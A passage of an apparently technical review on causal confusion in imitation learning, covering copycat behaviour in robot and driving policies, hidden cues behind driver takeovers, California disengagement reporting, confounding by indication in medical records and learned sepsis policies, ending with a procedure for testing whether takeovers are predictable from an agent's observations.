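Recent findings differ on how much observation history harms a policy. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the copycat test on policies that receive the last 16 observations. Policies trained by ordinary regression still copied their past actions too much. Diffusion policies, a widely used type that refines random noise into a series of actions, had the opposite problem. By the paper's measure, their actions were 10 to 100 times less predictable from earlier ones than the expert's were.

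Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories do less harm than earlier papers suggest, given a suitable network design and enough demonstrations. With a more common design and only 50 demonstrations of one task, longer histories lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the success rate, as in earlier work. That result comes from a single training run. They suspect that the policy overfits, which then leads the robot into unfamiliar situations, and they write that no one has yet rigorously tested for causal confusion in diffusion policies.

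In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that even training a network to predict the relevant information did not help. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, so it needed to remember how many buttons it had already pressed. The researchers also trained its image encoder to predict that number. The predictions improved on new expert runs but got worse on the robot's own runs, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The encoder had apparently learned to infer the count from incidental features of the expert's runs. Mark and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of histories in the demonstrations. Their own method gives the policy only a few key frames from the past, such as those from when the robot pressed a button.

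The evidence is clearer for robots that follow written instructions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, on demonstrations in which one camera position always went with one instruction and a second position with another. When they gave the second instruction from the first camera position, the robot carried out the first instruction. It succeeded in 20% of trials when the pairings were swapped. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75%.

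More variety did not always help. In a simulated version with a smaller model, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on unfamiliar combinations dropped to zero, because the camera position now identified the task exactly.

Ordinary tests can miss this problem. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials across 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. The task could mostly be inferred from the scene. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that each demonstration contains many different images and actions but only one instruction, so images are easier to learn from. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) describes a similar failure in which a separate planner's suggested waypoints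 had almost no influence on a robot's movements.

Choosing demonstrations carefully can reduce causal confusion. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, each motion mostly occurred in front of one background color. The method estimates which demonstrations cause failures and removes them. In this task, that made the mix of colors and motions more even, and the retrained robot succeeded in 84% of trials.

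Evidence from current driving systems is weaker. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, took 3,888 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset and added alternative destinations, such as a left turn where the real car had gone straight. A planner trained by imitation reached 51% of the original destinations but only 21% of those in the enlarged set. However, the planner does not receive the destination, so it would often miss a new one even if it relied on all the right features. When Zhou and colleagues always followed whichever of its six proposed paths ended nearest the destination, it reached 31%. A version that added reinforcement learning and did receive the destination reached 50%, but it collided in 22% of scenes instead of 16%.

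### Why masking fails when the cue is hidden

In the brake-light example, some mask is correct because the pedestrian is on camera. If the cue is hidden, every mask over the visible features is wrong, and a search can return only the best available proxy. Pfrommer and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, giving the example of a driver who hears honking that the car's visual sensors cannot detect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that de Haan, Wen, Pfrommer and their colleagues do not explicitly model hidden confounders.

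Suppose the test car, which cannot hear sirens, has only one informative visible feature, whether there are cars at the kerb. A search then has two masks to compare. With the feature on, a policy that samples its actions misses 65 of the 100 sirens on the training streets and brakes needlessly at 65 of the other 900 junctions, making 130 mistakes. With the feature off, it brakes at a random tenth of junctions and makes 180 mistakes. If all mistakes count equally, a search by rewards therefore keeps the feature.

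In the district with more cars at the kerb and fewer sirens, the same two policies make about 236 and 108 mistakes per 1,000 approaches. A search there would choose the better of the two masks by dropping the feature, but the car would still miss nine sirens in ten.

Expert queries have a similar problem. A driver who answers from recorded images cannot hear the siren either, and would say to drive on. The search would then learn to disregard the cars at the kerb but learn nothing about ambulances. A driver who answers from inside the moving car does hear the siren, so the answers would correlate with cars at the kerb, just as the original takeovers did.

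Developers could also park cars at the kerb at random before each run. The driver's braking would then be unrelated to the parked cars, so Pfrommer and colleagues' method would mask them. Like data from more varied districts, this would fix only the needless braking.

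## Takeovers by drivers who notice what the vehicle does not

A search over an agent's inputs cannot find a cue they don't contain. To supply the cue, developers need to know what drivers act on and where that information is lost from the record. Recordings of ordinary drivers switching off driver assistance help show this, as do the reports that California has required from companies testing self-driving cars.

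### Where a cue drops out

Sometimes no sensor recorded the cue, as when a siren sounds near a car without a microphone. In other cases a sensor recorded it, but the designers did not pass it to the policy. Many driving systems condense camera and radar data into a list of tracked objects with positions and speeds. A policy that receives only this list cannot react to a vehicle that the tracker missed, even if the vehicle is clearly visible in the video.

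The repairs differ most in whether they make old data more useful. If a sensor recorded the cue, developers can extract it from stored recordings and retrain on takeovers they already have. A new sensor helps only with takeovers after it is installed.

| What moved the driver | What the record usually holds | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A siren, a horn, a smell of burning | Nothing, without a suitable sensor | Add the sensor |
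| A lurch or vibration | Motion-sensor readings | Pass the readings to the policy |
| A pedestrian's wave or eye contact | Camera images, but only a moving box in the object list | Give the policy the images, or extract posture and gaze |
| A vehicle the tracker missed | Camera images, but no entry in the object list | Run a better tracker on the stored video |
| Local knowledge, such as when a school lets out | Nothing in the scene | Add it to the map |
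| A dispatcher's instruction | A call or message outside the vehicle's log | Send it through a channel that the log stores |
| A changed plan | At most a turn signal | Log the destination |
| Discomfort or distrust | The driving that prompted it, but not the feeling | Ask the driver |

Local emergency officials in California may now close an area by sending companies an electronic message, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. It can store the message with the rest of the car's data. Without such a message, a safety driver might learn of the closure from a phone call or an officer in the road, which the log would not record.

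Researchers have paid less attention to takeovers that drivers start than to those that the car requests. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) describes an earlier study of 739 driver-initiated takeovers by eight Cadillac and eight Tesla drivers. That study classed the takeovers as normal, braking, accelerating or evasive, categories that describe the drivers' actions more than their reasons. Earlier work has also sorted drivers' reasons into strategic, maneuver and control reasons. Roughly, these concern where to go, what to do next in traffic, and how to steer and brake from moment to moment.

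### Takeovers in everyday assisted driving

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a much larger collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, recorded on 2,585 drives in 99 car models. The cars had assistance systems that control speed and steering while the driver supervises. Some recordings come from the researchers' own drives around Tampa, Florida, and others from volunteers. These are ordinary drivers, not professional safety drivers, so their mix of reasons for taking over may be quite different from that in a self-driving test fleet.

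Each clip runs from ten seconds before the assistance switched off to ten seconds after. It combines video of the road ahead with speed, steering, pedal use, motion-sensor readings and the tracked position of the vehicle ahead in the same lane. The listed data include no sound, no view of the driver and no stated reason for the takeover.

Drivers were turning in 4,192 clips, changing lanes in 2,581, and stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar control in 3,090. Together these make up 60% of the collection, so most of the takeovers were not corrections of a mistake. The traffic light is often visible on the video, and the driver steps in because the assistance cannot handle it. A turn, however, depends on where the driver wants to go, which the camera cannot record. If developers trained a policy to imitate the turns without logging the destination, it would learn to leave its lane at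 random at some junctions.

Wang and Zhou filtered out these maneuvers with rules based on signals such as steering and turn indicators, and reviewers then watched the clips. This left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or following. In a blind check, reviewers relabeled 325 clips and agreed with the original labels 79% of the time, so even people who watch the whole video sometimes disagree about the type of takeover.

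The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by hand. A takeover counted as safety-critical if it met any of nine criteria, such as braking harder than 5 m/s² or a time to collision below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The researchers labeled each case by situation, and a case could have several labels. The most common situation was rapid closing on a lead vehicle, with 323 cases (43%). Others were sharp curves (122), a large or very close vehicle alongside (107) and another vehicle cutting in (82).

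In 97 of the 749 cases (13% of all cases and about 30% of the rapid closings), a lead vehicle was visible on the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the logged signals. The camera had recorded the driver's likely reason for braking, but a policy that received only the logged lead-vehicle signals would not have that information. In that policy's data, the driver would appear to have braked for nothing or for something farther away.

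Wang and Zhou do not identify the cause of these discrepancies, which could lie in a sensor, the tracking software or the manufacturer's controller. About two-thirds of the clips come from factory-installed systems, and the recordings do not show which vehicle those systems were following. In some of the 97 cases, then, the car may have been tracking the lead vehicle correctly while the log was wrong. This difference matters for judging the car, but a policy trained on the log would be misled either way.

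The 13% applies to takeovers selected for danger and cannot be extended to takeovers in general. It may be too low even for dangerous ones, because two of the nine criteria require a logged lead vehicle. If the log missed the vehicle throughout, the takeover could qualify only under another criterion, such as hard braking.

In 2,031 of the recorded takeovers, the car was still closing on the lead vehicle when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Braking takes time to work, so danger that built up under assistance often peaked under human control. A learner that judges actions by what follows them would wrongly attribute that danger to the driver.

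### Predicting takeovers from the recorded signals

Wang and Zhou then tested how well the logged signals predict when the assistance will switch off. Their main measure is looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. A car that is 50 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a looming of 0.2 per second, which corresponds to a time to collision of five seconds.

They first fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after a takeover:

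a = −3.21 · v^0.74 · s^−0.22 · Λ

Here a is the commanded acceleration, v the car's speed, s the gap and Λ the looming. The gap and looming are measured about a third of a second earlier. People brake harder when looming is greater, and harder still at high speed. For a given moment of assisted driving, the researchers simulated how this average human would have driven starting one second earlier. If the real car's looming ended up higher than the simulated car's, they call the difference excess looming.

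The prediction model estimates the chance that the assistance will switch off in the next quarter of a second. It uses looming, its rate of change, excess looming, closing speed, the car's own speed and a few control variables. It does not use the driver's pedal or steering inputs. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second, so a model that received those inputs would partly be detecting the takeover instead of predicting it.

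The data comprised 1,887 episodes in which a car was closing on a lead vehicle, and 308 of them ended in a disengagement within three seconds. Wang and Zhou report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen quarter-second in which the assistance switched off higher than one in which it stayed on. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On drivers the model had not been trained on, adding excess looming raised AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. The improvement is small, though its 95% range of 0.002 to 0.017 excludes zero.

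AUROC measures ranking, so it does not show how many takeovers a practical alarm would catch. At a threshold that set off false alarms in about 5% of the comparison episodes, the model caught 148 of the 308 disengagements, just under half, and 90 of those at least a second ahead.

Hidden cues could explain some of the misses, but so could differences in drivers' caution or events visible in the video, which the model did not use. Separating these explanations requires comparing predictions from different sets of inputs. The sample is also poorly suited to studying vehicles that the tracker missed, because it included episodes ending in a disengagement only if the log contained a lead vehicle for at least 90% of the surrounding seconds. Even a much higher AUROC on this sample would therefore provide little information about takeovers prompted by an untracked vehicle.

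### The causes that test companies reported

California's reports come closer to the situation of a safety driver supervising a self-driving car, and they state a cause. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) cites the frequently repeated finding that test drivers started about 80% of disengagements because they felt uncomfortable or wanted to be cautious.

In the original study, *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) used language models to extract causes from disengagement reports for 2014 to 2020. They left out very short descriptions and the highly repetitive records from Apple and Uber. Of the 9,511 disengagements they sorted by initiator and cause, test drivers had started 7,761 (82%).

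| Coded cause of driver-started disengagements | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the driving system | 5,493 | 71% |
| Human factors: the test driver | 1,534 | 20% |
| Human factors: other drivers and vehicles | 337 | 4% |
| Environment and other | 397 | 5% |

The 80% figure is correct. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues suggest discomfort as an interpretation of why drivers step in, but it was not the main coded cause. Both accounts can be true. A driver may feel uneasy because the software planned a bad turn, which the company then reports as a planning error.

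We cannot tell from either account how often a driver acted on something the car could not sense. The companies write the descriptions, and many are boilerplate. Ward found only 312 distinct descriptions in the 6,584 reports for 2023. In one, the driver judged the car too close to the edge of the lane, and the company listed the root cause as "object, lane detection or other issue". An Uber record from 2018 gives the cause as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which could cover a reaction to a siren or to something unrelated to the road. A company that looks for the cause in the car's log is also more likely to find a software error than a sound the log never contained. The lack of a category for sirens is therefore weak evidence that they rarely matter.

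### What California collects now

The state has since dropped these reports. The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases in which the technology failed or the test driver had to take control immediately to operate the vehicle safely. That wording would include a driver braking for an ambulance that the car had not detected. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old requirement more broadly, as covering any deactivation, even a routine or precautionary one. If companies were also unsure what to include, their counts are hard to compare.

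Under the rules adopted on April 28, 2026, which take effect in stages, companies report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure. A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported that, under the December 2025 draft, companies testing driverless vehicles would file monthly and those with deployment permits quarterly.

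A car without a microphone that drives through a green light is working as designed, so a takeover prompted by a siren would probably not count as a system failure. It might still appear in the new data on hard braking. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) gives the proposed threshold as a deceleration above 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour. But the braking record would not include the siren as the reason, because the department dropped a plan to make companies describe in their permit applications what contributed to each braking event. The plan would have required too much manual review.

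The department justifies the change by saying that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, had already argued against basing safety claims on trends in disengagements per mile, although they considered such trends useful for planning. The change is still a loss for research on hidden cues, because the precautionary takeovers that companies no longer have to report are the most likely to involve such cues.

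### Replaying a takeover without the driver

Developers also need to know whether a takeover was necessary. In its early road tests, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, used simulation to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. Such a simulation starts from the logged situation at the moment of the takeover. The driving software then controls a simulated car, the other road users follow their recorded paths or a model of their behavior, and engineers check whether the car hits anything.

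This is an attempt to answer the causal question of what follows from do(no takeover) in one particular situation. The answer is only as complete as the simulated scene. In the siren example, the hidden ambulance is missing from the simulation, so the simulated car crosses the junction safely and the takeover looks needless. A replay could wrongly dismiss up to 90 of the 100 takeovers in the earlier example of 1,000 junctions in this way. If engineers then removed the "needless" takeovers from the training data, they would delete the corrections that only a human could have supplied.

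Engineers can sometimes use later parts of the log to fill in what the replay is missing. If the ambulance drives past the camera a few seconds after the car has stopped, they can work out its earlier path and add it to the scene. This method fails if the ambulance turns off before the junction, and it cannot recover a phone call. For the discrepancies in ADAS-TO, a simulation built from the logged lead vehicle would repeat the error, but one rebuilt from the video could include the missing vehicle.

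A complete scene would still leave the behavior of other road users uncertain, because their recorded movements were partly responses to a car that braked. Wang and Zhou give some idea of the size of this problem in simple car following. When they simulated the five seconds after a takeover, the typical error in the gap was 1.34 m if they supplied the lead vehicle's real motion and 1.84 m if they extrapolated it. Their simulation used the model of human braking, not a car's driving software, and they note that their recordings do not show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

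### Adding a microphone

The direct fix for sirens is to give the vehicle a microphone, and Waymo's external audio receivers show that this is practical. In a January 2026 draft of its new rules, the California DMV (2026) asks applicants for driverless testing permits to describe how their cars detect an active emergency vehicle, whether by sight, sound or both, though that passage does not require a microphone.

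An imperfect detector can still help. Suppose the test car has one that registers 80% of sirens and gives a false alarm at 1% of junctions without a siren. On the training streets, with 100 sirens in 1,000 approaches, the driver takes over at 81% of junctions where the detector fires and at 3% of junctions where it does not. A policy that learns these rates and samples its actions from them brakes for about 65 of the 100 sirens, compared with 35 when it relied on cars at the kerb.

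The larger gain comes in the district with more parked cars, where only 10 of 1,000 approaches have a siren. The policy with the detector brakes for six or seven of those 10 and at about 38 other junctions. The policy that relied on parked cars braked at about 231 junctions, including two or three where an ambulance was coming. The policy with the detector still brakes needlessly more often than the driver, partly because false alarms make up a larger share of detections where sirens are rare.

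If developers combine old and new logs and enter "no siren" for approaches recorded before the microphone was fitted, the old takeovers will look like braking without a siren. With 1,000 old approaches and 1,000 new ones, the learned braking rate without a detected siren would rise from 3% to about 7%. Developers should instead mark the old entries as recorded without a microphone, so that the policy can treat them separately.

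## Confounding by indication in medical records

Epidemiologists encountered this problem in hospital records long before anyone recorded human overseers taking over from learning agents. Doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, and they judge this partly by signs they don't record, such as a gray complexion or a sudden change in manner. The treated patients may then die more often than the untreated ones, so the treatment appears to cause the deaths it is meant to prevent.

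An indication is a medical reason for giving a treatment. *Assessment and Control for Confounding by Indication in Observational Studies* (Psaty, Koepsell and colleagues, 1999) uses "confounding by indication" for cases in which a drug is a marker for a condition that both prompts doctors to prescribe the drug and raises the risk of the outcome under study. The usual source for the phrase is Olli Miettinen's 1983 paper *The need for randomization in the study of intended effects*. The word "confounding" is older, and *The history of confounding* (Vandenbroucke, 2002) traces it to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who in the 1930s deliberately mixed some effects to simplify agricultural experiments. By 1959 Leslie Kish, who worked on methods for social research, was using it for outside influences that a researcher had failed to control.

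Intended effects are the hardest to study because a doctor who prescribes a drug to prevent heart attacks chooses patients by their risk of having one. Unexpected side effects are easier to study. Psaty and colleagues give the example of blood clots in women who took early oral contraceptives. Doctors who did not suspect the danger could not consider it when prescribing the pill. Takeovers pose the same problem as the heart drug because drivers take over to prevent collisions when they think one is likely.

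### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with the same disease. Doctors judge 400 of them to be in serious condition and give a drug mainly to those patients. Suppose also that who gets the drug is random among patients the doctors judge to be in the same condition.

| Doctor's judgment | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 90 of 300 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
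| Mild | 4 of 100 (4%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| All patients | 94 of 400 (23.5%) | 70 of 600 (11.7%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But if the records leave out the doctors' judgment, a learner has only the bottom row, where patients on the drug die twice as often.

An agent trained on that row would learn to withhold the drug. Its developers might then estimate the death rate under this policy from the 600 untreated patients, and expect 11.7% to die, compared with 16.4% under the doctors. In fact 19.6% would die, because the serious cases would now go without the drug too. Giving everyone the drug would lower the rate to 14.4%.

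A crude severity score in the records would correct only part of the error, because doctors would still be more likely to treat the sicker patients among those with the same score.

### Test times and asthma

A doctor's decision to order a test can reveal more about the patient than the result does. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients who had contact with two Boston hospitals within one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they checked whether patients with an order for the test were more or less likely to be alive three years later than other patients of the same age, sex and race. The existence of an order, regardless of the result, predicted survival for 233 of the tests.

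They then compared the test result with the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the last test of the same kind). The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing predicted better than the result for 118 of them (68%).

One example is the white blood cell count, which can indicate an infection or leukemia. Among patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived for three years. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count survived that long. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a normal result at that hour was a worse sign than an abnormal one in the afternoon. Whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained only part of this difference.

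Agniel and colleagues write that an order at 4 am "captures the physician's experience, intuition" and assessment of the patient, most of which appears nowhere else in the record. They used deliberately simple models, and some blood values also vary over the day for biological reasons, so the 68% does not measure how much doctors know beyond the record, but it shows how easily a learner could mistake hospital routine for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes an apparent daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that arose partly because sicker patients were tested more often. The problem persists in current work, and *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* lists tests ordered on clinical suspicion among its main sources of bias.

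A different variable was missing in a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule correctly described the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without such care, they would have been at much higher risk.

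Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a newer model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model's 46 features included asthma but nothing about care after admission, so it had data on the reason for the treatment but not on the treatment itself, the reverse of the drug example. In causal notation, P(death | asthma) was low, but P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), which a doctor needs when deciding whom to send home, was high.

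The newer model adds up a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so a person can find the asthma score and correct it. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, but the team decided not to use them on patients because nobody could check them for similar errors. That caution looks justified, since chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk in the newer model. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

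Doctors explained the asthma rule when the team asked them about it at the next project meeting, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk. They thought people with asthma probably also pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. The 46 features cannot separate this effect from that of intensive care.

### Learned policies for sepsis

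In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and adjust the doses as the patient's condition changes. The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, learned a dosing policy from intensive care records by reinforcement learning.

Rhee (2026) recounts in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* that the policy's reported survival gains came from weighted importance sampling, which gives the most weight to past patients whose doctors treated them as the policy would have. The developers in the drug example did much the same when they judged their policy by the untreated patients. Weighted importance sampling goes wrong in the same way if doctors acted on information missing from the records. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance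 and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that such policies assume no unmeasured confounding, which it calls rarely true, and gives a clinician's overall impression of the patient as an example of what goes unrecorded.

Critics have also raised practical objections. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) summarizes an attempt to apply the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour and 49% had received no treatment. Weighting can also leave a very small effective sample, which in Rhee's own stroke data was 0.21% of the full sample.

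In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when patients already on norepinephrine should start a second vasopressor, vasopressin. Their data covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The learned rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in the hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% range 0.73 to 0.91).

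The adjustment can only account for differences that the hospitals recorded. Suppose a doctor held vasopressin back because the family had chosen comfort care, and the data omitted that choice. The patient's death would then count as evidence for the rule. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis had not shown a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule for when to start the drug, so they don't refute it, but they are a reason to run a trial of the rule itself. Lesnick, a clinician who summarized the study for colleagues, found it interesting but not a reason to change practice yet.

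Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, argue that unrecorded comfort care has already distorted a learned policy. Guidelines for septic shock recommend closer treatment when lactate, a blood marker of strain on the body's tissues, is high. But when doctors and families decide to stop prolonging a patient's life, staff reduce vasopressors even though the patient is getting worse. The database they used has no label for such decisions.

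They trained one model to imitate doctors' doses from recent measurements, earlier doses and a target outcome. Then they set the lactate value in the test records to each of 15 levels and left everything else unchanged, which applies do(lactate) to the model's input. As lactate rose, the recommended treatment fell to about 15% below its starting level, then partly recovered at the highest values. A second model, which did not receive earlier doses, increased treatment by about 10%. Standard evaluation had favored the first model. Its error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the second, and its estimated value was also slightly higher.

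This test exposed a dangerous response that standard measures missed, but the comfort-care explanation is unconfirmed because the records contain no labels to check it against. The first model may also have copied earlier doses, as in the copycat problem. The two models differ in both their training methods and their inputs, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. The lactate results come from a single training run of each model.

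Severity can distort a policy even when the records include it. Rhee trained policies to choose among six drug strategies for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward depended mainly on how disabled a patient was three months later. One version also penalized early deterioration, and its policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 reward points (p = 0.0002). But disability after three months depends heavily on the initial severity of the stroke. Rhee therefore trained another model to predict each patient's outcome from pre-treatment information, and based the reward on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes.

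The apparent gain shrank to 0.0025, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Rhee estimates that the correction could remove about a quarter of a real treatment effect, but the gain fell by three-quarters. A sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders had not detected a problem with the original result, because this confounder was in the data and entered through the reward.

### Remedies by study design

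Randomization assigns treatment by chance, so the doctor's unrecorded impressions cannot influence who gets it. In the drug example, tossing a coin for each patient would put about 200 serious and 300 mild cases in each group. The death rates would be about 14.4% with the drug and 19.6% without it. The comparison assumes that the groups are large enough to keep chance differences small and that most patients keep to their assigned treatment. Vandenbroucke recalls a diabetes trial in which more patients on tablets died of heart disease. Critics replied that the tablet group happened to be slightly older at the start and to include more people with a history of angina (chest pain caused by heart disease).

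If a trial is impossible, researchers can compare a drug with an active comparator, which is another drug that doctors prescribe for the same reason. Psaty and colleagues illustrate this with a study of heart attacks among people treated for high blood pressure. Some took short-acting calcium channel blockers, which doctors also prescribe for angina. Angina raises the risk of a heart attack, so it would be unfair to compare these people with people on a drug that doctors don't use for angina. Beta-blockers treat both conditions. Users of calcium channel blockers had 1.78 times the heart attack risk of beta-blocker users, or 1.57 times after adjustment for heart disease and other recorded factors.

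An active-comparator study assumes that both groups were equally ill, which is false if doctors reserve one drug for sicker patients. Psaty and colleagues calculate that only a strong hidden confounder could explain the remaining difference. Later randomized trials did not find an excess of heart attacks that large, but they tested longer-acting calcium channel blockers, so they do not settle whether the earlier estimate was wrong. An active comparator also cannot show whether patients needed treatment at all. Similarly, comparing drivers who braked with drivers who steered in similar emergencies would not show whether they needed to take over.

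In target trial emulation, researchers write down the randomized trial they would like to run and then apply its rules to existing records. They specify who could join, which treatments they are comparing and when follow-up starts. This prevents errors such as comparing long-term users of a drug, who have already survived its early risks, with people who never took it. Researchers must still assume that the records contain every important reason for the choice of treatment.

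In the Nurses' Health Study, an observational study in the United States, women who took hormones after menopause had roughly 40% less coronary heart disease than women who did not, even after adjustment for other risk factors. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormones or a placebo, reported 29% more coronary heart disease in the hormone group than in the placebo group. Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the nurses' data in 2008 as if it came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. Their results were much closer to those of the randomized trial. If the main fault in the original comparison was which women it compared and when follow-up began, adjusting for more risk factors would not have fixed it.

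A negative control tests for confounding by looking for an effect where there cannot be one. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues found that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die than unvaccinated ones even before the flu season began. The flu vaccine could not have caused this difference, so the vaccinated people must have been healthier to start with. The test works only if the same hidden differences affect both the control outcome and the outcome of interest, and otherwise finding no association is little reassurance.

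### A takeover as a measurement

Ordering a blood test at 4 am and taking the wheel both reflect a person's judgment of the situation, so the decision to act gives information about that situation. In the example with 1,000 junctions, a siren was sounding at 10% of all junctions but at 90% of those where the driver took over. A takeover is far better evidence of a siren than anything the car's own sensors provide, but the car gets it only once the driver has acted.

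*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) applies the same model to doctors and drivers. A doctor responds to how severe an illness is, and a driver responds to how well the road grips, but the learner has only noisy measurements of these conditions. Behavioral cloning can then produce a biased policy if the conditions or the measurements change after training.

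The asthma error could also arise in driving. If safety drivers always take over near schools, the logs will contain few accidents there. A model that predicts accidents from location alone would then rate school streets as safe, even though the takeovers made them so. An overseer may also stop correcting a robot after giving up on its attempt, much as a hospital withdraws treatment from a dying patient. A method that takes the absence of a takeover as approval, such as Korkmaz and Bıyık's, would then learn from some of the robot's worst attempts.

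### What an agent's designers can do

Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomize patients' care just to collect data for a learning algorithm. Designers of agents have more freedom in what they collect. A medical record normally contains only the treatment the doctor chose, but an agent's software can log both the human's action and the one the agent proposed while the human had control, as Conrad and colleagues do with drones. Designers can then separate takeovers in which the human did something different from those in which the agent was about to do the same.

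They can also randomize choices that carry little risk. Suppose a car can safely pass an empty junction at either 20 or 25 miles per hour, and its software picks one at random. Sirens cannot influence the pick, so a difference in takeover rates between the two speeds shows how speed affects the driver's decision. But nobody could justify randomizing whether the car stops for an ambulance, so this approach leaves out the situations where a hidden cue matters most.

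Designers can ask the overseer about factors the agent cannot observe. The pneumonia team relied on doctors to explain a pattern in old records, but a safety driver can report hearing a siren seconds after braking.

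## Testing whether takeovers can be predicted from the agent's observations

Before questioning overseers or installing new sensors, developers can check whether their log is missing information by comparing two predictors of takeovers. One receives only the agent's observations, and the other receives more. If those observations contained every reason for a takeover, the first predictor could do as well as the second.

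### The procedure

1. Collect moments when the agent was in control, and mark each with whether the overseer took over within the next second.
2. Set aside some overseers and some sites entirely for testing.
3. Train a basic predictor on the agent's exact input, with the same sensors and the same length of history that the policy receives.
4. Train an extended predictor of the same design that also receives candidate cues, such as sound, a wider camera view or the overseer's notes.
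5. Compare the two on the test data by log loss and calibration.

Log loss is the average, over all moments, of the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened next. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and a prediction of 50% has a loss of one bit whether or not a takeover follows. A predictor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often takeovers occur, so that, for example, takeovers follow 10% of the moments to which it gives a probability of 10%.

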